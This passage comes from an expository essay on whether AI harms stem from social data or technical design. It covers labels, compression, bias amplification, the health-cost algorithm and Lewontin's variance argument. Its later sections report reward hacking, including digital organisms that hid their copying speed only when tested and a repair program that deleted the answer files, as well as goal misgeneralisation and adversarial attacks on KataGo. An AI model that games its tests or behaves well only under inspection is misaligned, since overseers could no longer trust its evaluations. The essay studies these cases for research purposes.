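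The additive scale usually suits a public authority best, because it measures effects in numbers of people. Out of 1,000 honest harbour claimants, the worst version flags 300. New labels alone would spare 240 of them, and going back to the full model alone would spare 200. Doing both would spare 280, far fewer than the sum of 440, so a city that has already paid for new labels should expect the full model to spare only 40 more.

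Even the interaction does not show exactly how many people were harmed only because both causes were present. Epidemiologists treat this as a separate problem. *Unraveling Causality* (Suzuki, 2025) contrasts counterfactual "what if?" questions with the question "why does it happen?", which researchers answer by listing the sets of conditions that together make an outcome inevitable. In the mechanism just described, 16 claimants in every 100 needed both causes to be harmed. But suppose that 4 claimants are so close to the line that either cause alone would push them over it. Those 4 are then counted in both the 8 and the 4, and 20 claimants needed both causes. (This assumes that neither cause ever protects anyone.) The table is the same in both cases. To distinguish them, the city would have to run all four models on each claim and compare the lists of names.

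### Why there may be no true shares

After a harm occurs, people tend to ask how much of it had social causes and how much had technical ones. In *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) distinguish this kind of backward-looking question from the usual one about what an intervention will do, and propose a quantitative framework for dividing responsibility between two risk factors.

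A simple approach is to calculate what fraction of the harm would disappear without each cause. Without the original labels, wrongful flags fall from 30% to 6%, so 80% of them disappear. Without compression they fall to 10%, so 67% disappear. The fractions add up to 147% because a claimant who was wrongly flagged only when both causes were present is counted once for each. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* shows that such fractions can fail to add up even when nobody has both exposures.

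People who forget this can draw badly wrong conclusions. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* describes how people have used reports that the major risk factors account for about 25% of breast cancer to imply that the other 75% has no known cause. Similarly, restoring the full model would remove two thirds of the city's wrongful flags, but someone who hears that 80% of them depend on biased labels may decide that technology can explain at most 20%.

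The Shapley value, a rule that economists use to divide the gains from cooperation, gives shares that do add up to the total. To calculate it, we introduce the causes in every possible order and average what each one adds. If the biased labels come first, they add 8 points and compression then adds 20. If compression comes first, it adds 4 points and the labels then add 24. The labels' average is 16 points and compression's is 12, for a total of 28.

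Splitting the 16 points of interaction equally is a convention. Someone else could split them in proportion to what each cause does alone, which would bring the labels' total to about 19 points and compression's to about 9. For the same model and the same claimants, compression's share of the increase is 14% if it comes first, 71% if it comes last and 43% if the two are averaged.

*The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a 1974 paper by the geneticist Richard Lewontin (reprinted as Lewontin, 2006), explains why causes can be hard to separate by distinguishing two tasks that people often confuse. The first is deciding which of two alternative causes lies behind a case, as when a doctor asks whether a disorder comes from a single rare gene. The second is dividing up an effect that several causes produced jointly. If two men lay bricks, we can count each man's bricks. But if one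 man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks doesn't show who built more of the wall.

Scientists had tried to get around this by studying variation. They could not say how many inches of a man's height came from his genes, so they asked how much of the difference between people went with differences in genes. The standard method, the analysis of variance, uses this equation:

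Y − μ = (G − μ) + (E − μ) + GE + e

Y is one individual's height and μ is the population average. G is the average for everyone with the same genes, E is the average for everyone in the same environment, GE is the interaction, and e is whatever remains. Lewontin objected that G and E are averages over a particular population, so the result describes that population at that time and is not a general law about genes.

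The city's figures illustrate his point. Labels and compression can work in exactly the same way in two countries, yet a statistician would attribute the variation in wrongful flags to a different cause in each. If every city in the first country runs the compressed model and only the labels differ, the rates vary between 6% and 30%, all of it attributed to the labels. If every city in the second has biased labels and only the models differ, the rates vary between 10% and 30%, all of it attributed to compression.

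Lewontin also showed that removing a source of variation can increase the total variation. Suppose a country has equal numbers of cities in each of the four cells of the table. The variance of their rates is 116 squared percentage points. If the government orders every city to use the compressed model, the cities no longer differ in design, but the variance rises to 144 because the labels affect the rates more with that model.

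Lewontin allowed that dividing an outcome into shares by cause makes sense only when the effects simply add, meaning each cause makes the same difference whatever the other is doing. A researcher who wants to report shares for an AI failure should therefore first check whether the causes interact. Lewontin warned that a small interaction in one population is weak evidence that effects add, since the population may include only a narrow range of conditions.

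The philosopher Elliott Sober returned to the problem in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988), where he separated how much a cause contributed in a single case from how much of the variation in a group it accounts for. When gravity and an electric charge both act on a particle, a physicist can work out each force from facts about that particle alone. But an analysis of variance needs a population, and its result can change when other members of the population do. Northcott (2006) goes further in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, arguing that the method measures the strength of causes poorly even for whole populations.

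### Necessary causes are not all alike

If nobody can say how much of a harm each cause produced, it may seem that nobody can tell the causes apart either. Biologists and philosophers have argued about a similar inference for decades.

Their dispute grew out of developmental systems theory, a group of views associated with Susan Oyama, Paul Griffiths and others. It holds that organisms inherit much more than DNA and that genes are one kind of developmental factor among many. Oyama wrote in 1985 that she wanted a view of causality that "gives formative weight to all necessary influences". Critics took the theory's supporters to be claiming causal parity, meaning that genes have the same standing as every other factor.

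*Varieties of Parity* (Stegmann, 2012) shows that this slogan covers several claims. The mildest is that development needs both genes and other factors, which almost every biologist accepts. The most extreme is that genes and other factors do not differ in what they contribute, which Griffiths dismissed as a straw man and Oyama also rejected. A more serious version comes from John Stuart Mill, who thought there was no scientific basis for calling one necessary factor the cause and the rest mere conditions. A dropped cigarette and the oxygen in the air are both necessary for a forest fire, and on Mill's view people call the cigarette the cause because of their own interests.

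Waters (2007), in *Causes that Make a Difference*, tries to answer Mill. A bacterium needs both DNA and an enzyme called RNA polymerase to make RNA. Its stretches of DNA differ but its polymerase molecules are all alike, so the differences among its RNA molecules come from the DNA. Waters therefore calls DNA the actual difference maker. The polymerase doesn't vary in ordinary cells, but changing it would change the RNA, so Waters calls it a potential difference maker.

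In animals and plants, other parts of the cell vary too, including the machinery that cuts and joins RNA. For these cases, Waters adds that DNA is a more specific cause, since it can take many forms and each tends to give a different product. Woodward also treats specificity as one way causes can differ. A church organ, for example, needs both air from the bellows and someone at the keys. The keys are the more specific cause of the tune because pressing different keys changes it, while the bellows can do little more than supply air or fail to.

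Waters's answer has met two good objections. *Is Actual Difference Making Actually Different?* (Northcott 2009) uses the example of an experiment on eye colour in fruit flies. The flies differed in one gene, which accounted for the differences in eye colour, but not in the proteins that eye colour also requires. If the experimenter had included flies that lacked one of those proteins, the protein would have made a difference too. The choice of population therefore partly determines what counts as the cause, and people make that choice for their own reasons.

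The other objection concerns cases without variation. In 1961 Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei put an artificial RNA made of one repeated letter into a cell extract and got a chain of one repeated amino acid. Stegmann observes that they credited the RNA with determining the chain, although neither varied. Weber (2017), in *Causal Selection vs Causal Parity in Biology*, adds that the precursors of red blood cells make only haemoglobin, yet biologists describe the role of genes there in the usual terms. Weber proposes measuring specificity over the changes that could normally happen in an organism, whether or not they do.

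These objections seriously weaken the idea that nature alone picks out "the" cause, but they do much less to weaken the idea that necessary causes differ in what they do. Northcott agrees that once someone has chosen the population and the effect, the facts determine which cause is the actual difference maker. Researchers need only this to compare two versions of an AI system.

Scholars often describe AI as sociotechnical, meaning that people, institutions and machines jointly produce what it does. This is true and uncontroversial, like the claim that development needs both genes and an environment. But it doesn't show that asking whether a failure is technical is pointless. People who draw that conclusion need a claim much closer to the extreme version of parity, which Oyama and Griffiths themselves rejected.

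In the city, a wrongful flag requires a welfare law, electricity, officials and claimants. None of these changed when the city replaced the full model with the compressed one and wrongful flags rose from 10% to 30%, so compression caused the rise. But the caseworkers' labels probably explain more specifically who was wrongly flagged. If the caseworkers had distrusted the market quarter, the model would have flagged more people there, and compression would have multiplied those errors instead. Wrongful flags are therefore concentrated in the harbour for mainly social reasons, although their tripling since last year has a technical cause.

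Researchers are also likely to find the kind of cause they know how to look for. *Causal selection in context* (2025) argues that in genetics, scientists' explanatory aims depend partly on the causes their existing methods can identify. The same may well be true of AI. A sociologist who spends six months in the welfare office will hear about the harbour's reputation, while an engineer who works only at the computer will find the effect of compression. Both causes are real, but each researcher may mistake one of them for the whole explanation.

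### Limits of the method

The removal test is hard to apply to language models because they can't be built without human text. Researchers can instead remove some of the text, for example by filtering out discussions of AI misconduct before pretraining, and see whether the misconduct becomes rarer. If it doesn't, the remaining text may still be responsible, because a model trained without any text about blackmail has still been trained on text about secrets, threats and bargains. Systems that learn without human examples allow a cleaner test, but only of whether a kind of behaviour requires imitation.

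People also choose the designs. The city compressed its model because a manager wanted to save money, so the budget caused the extra errors in the sense that it led to the compression. But the rate with the original labels will be 30% whatever the reason for compressing the model, and the manager could not have predicted from the budget that wrongful flags would triple.

The steps in between also matter because a seemingly technical effect can come about through people's actions. Lewontin describes a chain in which a person's metabolism affects their skin colour, their skin colour leads employers to discriminate against them, and the discrimination lowers their income. In an analysis of variance, "economic success" would appear heritable, although employers do the discriminating. Similarly, if the compressed model returned its scores so quickly that investigators stopped checking them, more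 claimants would face a full investigation, and anyone who measured only investigations would attribute the increase to the model's accuracy. The city should therefore measure the flags and the investigations separately.

Some factors are difficult to classify as technical or social. A reward in reinforcement learning is a number in a program, but it also reflects what a company wants. In a variation test, researchers have to hold the reward fixed if they count it as social, but can change it if they count it as technical. They should classify it before the experiment so that they can't reclassify it to suit the result.

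Every result also depends on what the model is compared with. With the original labels, the compressed model's flag rate for honest harbour claimants is 20 percentage points higher than the full model's. But suppose caseworkers wrongly flagged 35% of these claimants when they chose cases by hand. Even the worst of the four versions would then be 5 points better than the caseworkers. An engineer choosing which model to install needs the first comparison, while a council deciding whether to use a model at all needs the second.

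## How much bias does a model inherit, and how much does it add?

The data scientists in the invented city could retrain their model on new labels and see what changed. Researchers who study commercial systems rarely can, because companies keep the training data and the objective private. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had unusually good access to one such system, the American healthcare algorithm that predicted spending in place of medical need. They found a clear case of bias inherited from society.

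### Cost as a stand-in for need

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses extra nursing and more appointments. Places are scarce, so an algorithm helps choose who gets them. It uses a year of each patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, prescriptions and past costs but not race, to predict the cost of their care the following year. The health system automatically puts forward patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost and asks doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. By industry estimates, tools of this kind are used to score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

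Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital. At the 97th percentile of the algorithm's risk score, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Yet the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. The difference in health at the same score arose because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The likely reasons include poverty, which makes it harder to get to a doctor, as well as discrimination and a distrust of medicine that has historical causes.

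The researchers then trained three models that differed only in their label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up. This is a removal test, with the spending record as the suspected source. HealthExec reports that a label combining health and cost reduced the bias by 84%. Obermeyer said the fix required neither new data nor a "fancier kind of neural network", according to Mic's *Popular health care algorithm shows bias against Black patients, study finds*.

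Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected from picking at random among patients with the same scores.

Better engineering would not have helped much either. A model that predicted spending perfectly would still pass over sick Black patients, because the spending itself is unfair. This suggests a rough way to tell inherited bias from bias the model adds. As the model becomes more accurate, inherited bias remains, while added bias should shrink.

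### From 66% to 84%

Researchers call this added part bias amplification. It is the gap between a disparity in the training data and the disparity in the model's predictions. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, measured it in a collection of web photographs called imSitu, whose labels record an activity and who is doing it. For an activity o and a gender g, they defined a bias score:

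b(o, g) = c(o, g) / [c(o, man) + c(o, woman)]

Here c counts pictures, so b is the share of pictures of the activity in which the person has that gender. Amplification is b in the model's predictions for new pictures minus b in the training data.

Women were the cooks in 66% of the cooking pictures in the training data and in 84% of the model's predictions, an amplification of 0.18. Men's share fell by about half, from 33% to 16%. Cooking was an extreme case. The average amplification across all verbs was 0.05, and fewer than half of the verbs showed any. Amplification tended to be largest where the data were already lopsided, averaging 0.072 for verbs with a score above 0.7.

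It may seem odd that a model trained to fit its data should overshoot them. Suppose a model can tell the cook's gender in half of the pictures, while the other half are too dark or blurred. For the unclear ones, always answering "woman" is right 66% of the time. Answering "woman" at random in 66% of cases is right only 55% of the time (0.66² + 0.34²). A model trained to be right will therefore answer "woman" for every unclear picture, and its total will be half of 66% plus half of 100%, or 83%. The probabilities it computes may match the data perfectly, and the exaggeration appears only when it has to turn them into a single answer. (The share of unclear pictures is invented, so it is a coincidence that the total comes so close to the real 84%.)

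Zhao and colleagues also tried to reduce the amplification without retraining the model. They adjusted its predictions across the whole test set so that the gender ratio for each activity would stay within 0.05 of the ratio in the training data. This cut average amplification on imSitu by 40.5%, while accuracy fell only from 24.14% to 24.01%. The photographs and their labels had not changed, so they cannot explain the drop in amplification.

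### Corrections to the measure

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found three faults in this measure. One is that it counts only the group an activity is associated with, so it can miss a model that exaggerates how rarely another group appears with that activity.

Second, this measure ignores how common each group is overall. In COCO, another collection of photographs that Zhao and colleagues used, about 71% of the people are men, but men appear in only 56% of the pictures with ovens. Because 56% is more than half, the measure counts ovens as leaning male, even though men are less common in those pictures than in the collection overall. The model then reduced men's share of the oven pictures by a further 10 percentage points, and the measure counted this as a fall in bias.

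The third fault is that the measure mixes up two directions. Men appeared in 70% of COCO's keyboard pictures and in 83% of those the model labelled as having keyboards. The model might have seen a man and guessed at a keyboard, or seen a keyboard and guessed at a man. Wang and Russakovsky separate the two, writing A for the person's group, T for the task (here, spotting a keyboard) and a hat for the model's prediction:

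- From group to task: P(T̂ | A) − P(T | A)
- From task to group: P(Â | T) − P(A | T)

They reverse the sign where a group and a task occur together less often than chance would predict. For men and keyboards, the first measure is 0.0020 − 0.0032 = −0.0012, and the second is 0.78 − 0.70 = 0.08. The model was guessing gender from keyboards, and a developer who doesn't need the gender guess can drop it.

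Wang and Russakovsky found that, on the original measure, nearly all of the average amplification in COCO depended on the model's cut-off for labelling someone a man. The model labelled 75.6% of people as men, when 71.2% were. When they moved the cut-off so that the model predicted the right proportion of men, average amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001. The more elaborate remedy from 2017 had reduced it only to 0.021.

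Later papers have extended the measure. *Men Also Do Laundry* (2022) adapts it to several attributes at once. *DPA* (2024) compares how well a person's group predicts the true answer with how well it predicts the model's answer. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) applies the idea to captions.

All such measures need a baseline. Wang and Russakovsky tested which pronoun FitBERT, a language model that fills in blanks in sentences, would put with an occupation. They measured amplification in the same answers against three baselines. It was 0.137 compared with an even split between "he" and "she", 0.037 (with a margin of error of 0.031) compared with Wikipedia, which was part of the model's training text, and −0.125 compared with American labour statistics. Wikipedia is the best of these baselines for separating what the model added from what it inherited, and on that comparison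 the model added rather little.

A model can score zero on bias amplification and still be unfair. Wang and Russakovsky studied COMPAS, an American tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and found almost no amplification at most cut-offs. But at every realistic cut-off, one racial group had far more false alarms than the other. As with the health algorithm, a model that adds no bias can still pass on all the bias in its labels.

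### Amplification between groups with no history

When the groups are men and women, a sceptic can always suspect that the pictures contain an unnoticed social pattern. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, avoided this problem by inventing groups with no history of social prejudice. They took standard collections of small pictures, including pictures of clothes, and randomly split the kinds of object into a positive and a negative class. They then inverted some of the pictures, as in a photographic negative, and chose how closely inversion was associated with class. At one setting, they inverted 20% of the positive pictures and 80% of the negative ones.

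The networks still amplified the pattern when inversion was partly correlated with class, consistently relying on inversion more than the data warranted. There was nothing to amplify when inversion was unrelated to class, and no room to exaggerate when it matched class perfectly.

Hall and colleagues then kept the data fixed and varied the network from 8 layers to 110. The smallest and largest networks amplified bias more than those in between. The researchers suspect that a small network relies on inversion because it is easy to detect, while a large one can use both inversion and the object. They are more confident that amplification depends on whether the group is easier to recognise than the right answer. When they swapped the two, making the object the group and inversion the answer, the networks at first reduced the bias.

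By the variation test, this is strong evidence of a technically distinct effect. The evidence is narrow, though, because every task used small images with two classes and two groups, and today's large models do far more than classify images.

### Why rare cases lose accuracy first

Hooker (2021) argued in *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem"* that some model designs do more harm than others. She was disputing what she saw as a stubborn belief among researchers that a model only reflects the bias in its dataset. Much of the evidence concerns techniques that hardly affect a model's average accuracy but make it noticeably worse on rare cases.

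Training minimises average error, which is enough to produce this effect. Suppose that 40 of the invented city's 4,000 files concern people who live on boats, and that the model has room to learn only one more pattern. One pattern would reduce its error rate on the other 3,960 files from 6% to 4%, preventing about 79 mistakes. Another would make it correct on every boat-dweller's file, preventing at most 40. The model will learn the first pattern because that lowers the average error more, even if every label is correct and no caseworker was ever biased against people who live on boats.

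Pruning, the kind of compression that the invented city used, leaves a network less capacity for such patterns. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) describes a way to identify the pictures it affects. Researchers train many networks at each level of pruning and record the most common prediction for each picture. If that prediction differs between the pruned and the full networks, the picture counts as affected.

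*Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020) applied the approach to networks that predicted whether a person had blond hair, using CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces labelled for 40 attributes. Compressing the networks disproportionately affected pictures with rare attributes.

*Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) confirms that networks amplify bias both before and after compression, but warns that some CelebA labels are poor. Even people find it hard to judge whether a nose is pointy, and the usual cropped photographs often hide whether someone is wearing a necktie. This weakens the evidence, because some of a network's apparent failures on rare attributes may be labeling errors.

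Privacy techniques can also hurt rare groups. In differentially private training, engineers limit how far any one example can move the model and add random noise, so that nobody can work out who was in the data. Suppose each of the city's files can push a weight by at most one unit, and the noise is about 20 units. The 40 boat-dwellers' files can together push the weight by at most 40 units, so the noise is half as large as their largest combined effect, compared with half a per cent for the other 3,960 files. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) cites experiments from 2019 in which private training reduced the influence of underrepresented data and made models less accurate on it.

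Hooker says developers should also consider how long to train a model. Early in training, Hall and colleagues' networks were already accurate on the inverted pictures that fitted the overall pattern, but very poor on those that broke it. Accuracy on these exceptions improved much more slowly, which suggests that a developer who stops early to save money will keep more of those errors.

Hooker does not deny that data matter. Nieto, Larrazabal and colleagues, who agree with her, won an award for earlier research on how gender imbalance in medical images produces biased diagnostic models. Their paper *On the relationship between research parasites and fairness in machine learning* (2021) still argues that architecture, loss function and training method can each increase or reduce unfairness, and that a perfectly balanced dataset is often unobtainable. *Bias in the Machine?* summarises Hooker's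 point that, to repair the data, developers would have to know in advance which attributes lead to harm and have reliable labels for all of them.

Balancing the training data may not be enough to remove bias. *Model Compression Techniques in Biometrics Applications* (2024) notes that face-recognition models trained on an ethnically balanced collection still did better on Caucasian faces. *Gone With the Bits* (2025) reports something similar for nine neural networks that compress photographs of faces into very small files and reconstruct them. The reconstructions tended to lose African skin and hair types and Asian eye types, and balancing the training set by race did not remove the bias.

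The balanced sets rule out the simplest version of the data explanation, in which equal numbers from each race would be enough to produce equal results, but they do not prove that the design was at fault. *Gone With the Bits* traces part of the bias to an imbalance in visible features, which can persist when the racial totals are equal, and part to the way blurred faces are classified.

### Seven sources of harm

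Suresh and Guttag's framework helps to show where each of these effects enters. They name seven sources, and say that the categories can overlap.

| Source | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | The data are accurate, but the world they describe is unequal | Language models link "nurse" with women |
| Representation bias | Some people are scarce in the data | Few boat-dwellers in the city's files |
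| Measurement bias | A label or feature is a poor stand-in | Spending as a measure of medical need |
| Aggregation bias | One model covers groups that need different ones | Slang that a general model takes for a threat |
| Learning bias | Modelling choices widen gaps in performance | Pruning and privacy noise |
| Evaluation bias | The test data hide the failure | Face tests with few dark-skinned women |
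| Deployment bias | People use the model for something else | A reoffending score used to set sentences |

The health algorithm belongs under measurement bias. COMPAS does too, because police arrest people in some communities more readily than in others for the same conduct. Amplification fits best under learning bias. The badly placed cut-off in COCO is harder to classify, because a developer sets it after training and none of the seven sources quite covers that step.

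The sources of bias also affect one another. Suresh and Guttag point out that learning bias can worsen results for underrepresented groups, so collecting more examples of those groups could help prevent it. The extra data would then reduce a harm that had a technical cause, much as new labels protected claimants in the city whom compression would otherwise have harmed.

### Who bears the added bias

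Supporters of the inheritance thesis can accept all of these experiments and still have a good reply. They can say that social history determines which group a disparity harms, as in the invented city's harbour district, even if a model's design may determine how large the disparity becomes.

Much of the evidence fits the view that bias starts in the data, even when a model makes it worse. Zhao and colleagues' model mostly exaggerated biases already in the photographs. All nine networks in *Gone With the Bits* showed a similar pattern of bias, although the diffusion models among them, which produce very realistic pictures, made it worse for African skin types. Pruning hurts groups that are rare in the data, and which groups are rare in a collection of celebrity photographs depends on who becomes a celebrity. The inverted pictures were at a disadvantage only because Hall and colleagues had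 arranged it.

But history does not fully explain a model's bias. If Hall and colleagues' finding about ease of recognition also holds for groups of people, two groups could be equally disadvantaged in the data and still fare differently because one is easier for a network to recognize. Remedies can also introduce bias elsewhere. Wang and Russakovsky examined Equalizer, a captioning model designed to use words such as "man" and "woman" more accurately. In their examples it did so, but it also introduced stereotyped errors about what the person was doing. Amsterdam's reversed errors are also hard to predict from the caseworkers' own mistakes.

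The technical part of bias therefore includes what pruning, privacy noise and the position of a cut-off add to a disparity, and the inverted pictures show that such additions can arise without any social history. The disparity that women or Black people face is usually partly social and partly technical, because these mechanisms need an imbalance to act on. The two parts interact, so the disparity can't be divided neatly between them. The health algorithm's bias was almost entirely inherited, unless the choice of label counts as a technical decision, and even then the label did harm only because Black patients received less care.

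In the photographs, the inherited bias was usually larger than the bias the model added. Most verbs in imSitu leaned towards men, with an average score of 0.707, which is about 0.2 above an even split. The model's average amplification across all verbs was 0.05.

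## Do AI systems go wrong when they have learned nothing from people?

The models for welfare, healthcare and photographs all learned from records people had made. Other AI systems learn without human examples. They act in a game or simulated world, a program scores the results, and training favours whatever scored well. If such a system misbehaves, it can't have learned to do so from anyone's files, labels or writing, so these systems are the closest researchers have to a full removal test. People still supply the rules of the game and the scoring formula.

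Some of these systems use reinforcement learning. Others use digital evolution, in which a computer makes randomly changed copies of simulated creatures or small programs, then breeds from the copies that do best.

### A toppling pole and organisms that played dead

Under either method, a system can score well in a way its designers did not intend. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of it from people who work on digital evolution.

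Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures made of blocks to jump as high as possible. He first scored each creature by the highest point its centre of gravity reached. This mostly produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but sometimes it produced a tall tower that scored well by standing still. Krcah therefore changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that started nearest the ground. Some of the new creatures were again extremely tall, and their scores were nearly ten times better. Each was a long thin pole with a few large blocks at the top. It kicked its foot off the ground and swung it up into the air as it fell head first. This raised the lowest block very high, though the creature never jumped.

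Charles Ofria studied digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves and compete. In one experiment, he tried to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. His system paused at every mutation, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to climb. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, so the test did not detect how quickly they copied elsewhere.

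Ofria then gave the test environment the same random inputs as the normal one. Certain tasks sped up the organisms' copying, and the organisms evolved to perform those tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and if it passed, it could speed up later. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates down each family line and removing any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

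This required no planning by the organisms. The test deleted fast mutants that showed their speed, so the fast ones that survived were those that happened not to show it. Still, behaving well only under inspection is a familiar kind of cheating, and these organisms had no human text to learn it from. Sornette and colleagues trace the misconduct of language models to strategies in human writing. Ofria's result does not refute this, since language models are trained on a great deal of such writing, but it shows that a simple form of cheating can arise without imitation. It does not show whether coercion can too, because the organisms never threatened anyone.

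Another of the accounts is closer to how developers now train language models on code. GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to them, and scores each candidate by how many automatic tests it passes. In one experiment, the tests checked whether a sorting program's output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another, the score depended on how closely the output matched correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, after which it and all the other candidates received perfect scores. This case excludes human examples less completely, because GenProg starts from an existing program.

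Collections like this cannot show how common reward hacking is. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 stories from 90 submissions because the stories were surprising. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, a post for the AI company DeepMind, found about 60 cases, including a boat that kept circling to hit the same bonus targets instead of finishing its race. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites a more systematic experiment, in which researchers built imperfect rewards for nine settings and got reward hacking in five. That rate is high, but the researchers had made the rewards imperfect on purpose.

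There is also evidence that the flaw in the reward is only part of the cause. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments in which the training reward and the designers' intended outcome both improved at first, but then the outcome suddenly collapsed while the reward kept rising. Only the amount of training had changed, not the reward formula, so by the variation test this is a technically distinct effect.

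### Can an imperfect reward ever be safe?

Krcah's second formula was flawed too. Skalse and colleagues proved that, in one strict sense, even a more careful designer can almost never find a safe one.

They compare a true reward, which captures what the designer wants, with a proxy, which is what the system trains on. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the total reward it can expect. Two reward functions are hackable if they disagree about some pair of policies, π and π′:

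J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

One example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room has a true value of 1 to the owner.

- Suppose the proxy pays 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms. Cleaning only the attic then scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, although it leaves more of the house dirty. This proxy is hackable.
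- Suppose it pays 1 each for the attic and the bedroom. Now a plan with a higher proxy score never cleans fewer rooms than a plan with a lower one. This proxy is unhackable, even though it leaves out the kitchen.

The second result holds only if the robot follows a fixed plan. If it may also act at random, the proxy becomes hackable. For example, a robot that cleaned the attic one day in ten and did nothing else would have an average proxy score of 0.1, while one that cleaned the kitchen every day would score 0 despite doing ten times as much useful work.

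The theorem makes this general. It assumes an environment with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. Over the set of all stochastic policies, meaning those that may choose at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them is constant and so gives every policy the same score. (The full version also allows the uninteresting case in which both rank all policies identically.)

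The simplest part of the proof uses mixtures that choose at random between the best policy and the worst. Suppose that on the first reward, some policy scores the same as a mixture with a 30% chance of choosing the best, but on the second, it scores the same as a mixture with a 50% chance. A mixture with a 40% chance then beats that policy on the first reward and loses to it on the second, so the rewards are hackable. They can avoid this only if every policy matches the same mixture on both rewards, and then the two rewards rank all policies alike. This argument covers policies that can remember which option was chosen, and Skalse and colleagues prove the remaining case separately.

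The theorem proves that a bad pair of policies exists, not that training will move from the better one to the worse. The paper that proves it says hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking" and calls its own definition arguably too strict. Under that definition, a dishwashing robot's reward is hackable because some policy neglects the dishes and solves climate change, though no robot is likely to stumble on that policy. With a finite set of policies, there are always unhackable proxies that are neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) narrows the set to two policies, one of them a reference policy, and proves a guarantee for that set.

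The proof is not specific to machines. Skalse and colleagues mention universities that rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective and rise in the rankings. Any process that searches hard for a high score can run into reward hacking. Krcah's creatures did so without learning anything from people, so the problem's long history in society does not show that AI systems inherit it from there.

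### The coin at the end of the level

A system can also go wrong when its reward is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of each level, avoids monsters and other obstacles, and gets a reward only for reaching a coin. The researchers trained an agent on 100,000 different levels, all with the coin at the far right. They tested it on levels with the coin in a random place.

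The agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. It differs from reward hacking because the agent scores badly on the reward it trained on. In training, "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward, so nothing in the agent's experience favoured one over the other.

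It is hard to measure how often the agent pursued the wrong goal, because an agent running right will sometimes hit the coin by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment with 50,000 test levels. Their agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a policy that kept moving right, with random jumps, got it in 55.50%. The trained agent did less than 4 percentage points better than a policy that ignored the coin, and Armstrong and colleagues think even this gap may only reflect its skill at avoiding monsters. In one level, the trained agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it.

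Armstrong's company had a reason to stress the failure because it was promoting a proprietary remedy, which raised the figure to 71.70% once a person had picked the right goal from two candidates. But Langosco and colleagues had no such product, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the result independently.

When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent pursued the wrong goal much less often. In the replication, scattering the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough. The reward and the learning method stayed the same, so the gap in the agent's experience was part of the cause.

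That gap doesn't determine what the agent learns instead. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. No person had told it that colour mattered more than shape, and following either would have worked equally well in the training mazes. The preference must have come from the network and the way it learns.

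### Superhuman Go programs with a blind spot

In the board game Go, the reward is also correct, since a program trains to win and its designers want it to win. KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, learned by playing against itself, not from human games, although its developers added some knowledge by hand, such as a feature that marks stones open to a standard kind of capture.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program purely to beat the Go program KataGo. This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting where KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer. Yet the adversary is a poor Go player, and human amateurs beat it.

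The opponent wins because KataGo misjudges large groups of stones that form a ring. KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99%, often until one move before it loses the group. If this error came from copying people, it should look like one people make, but amateurs can easily learn to handle these positions.

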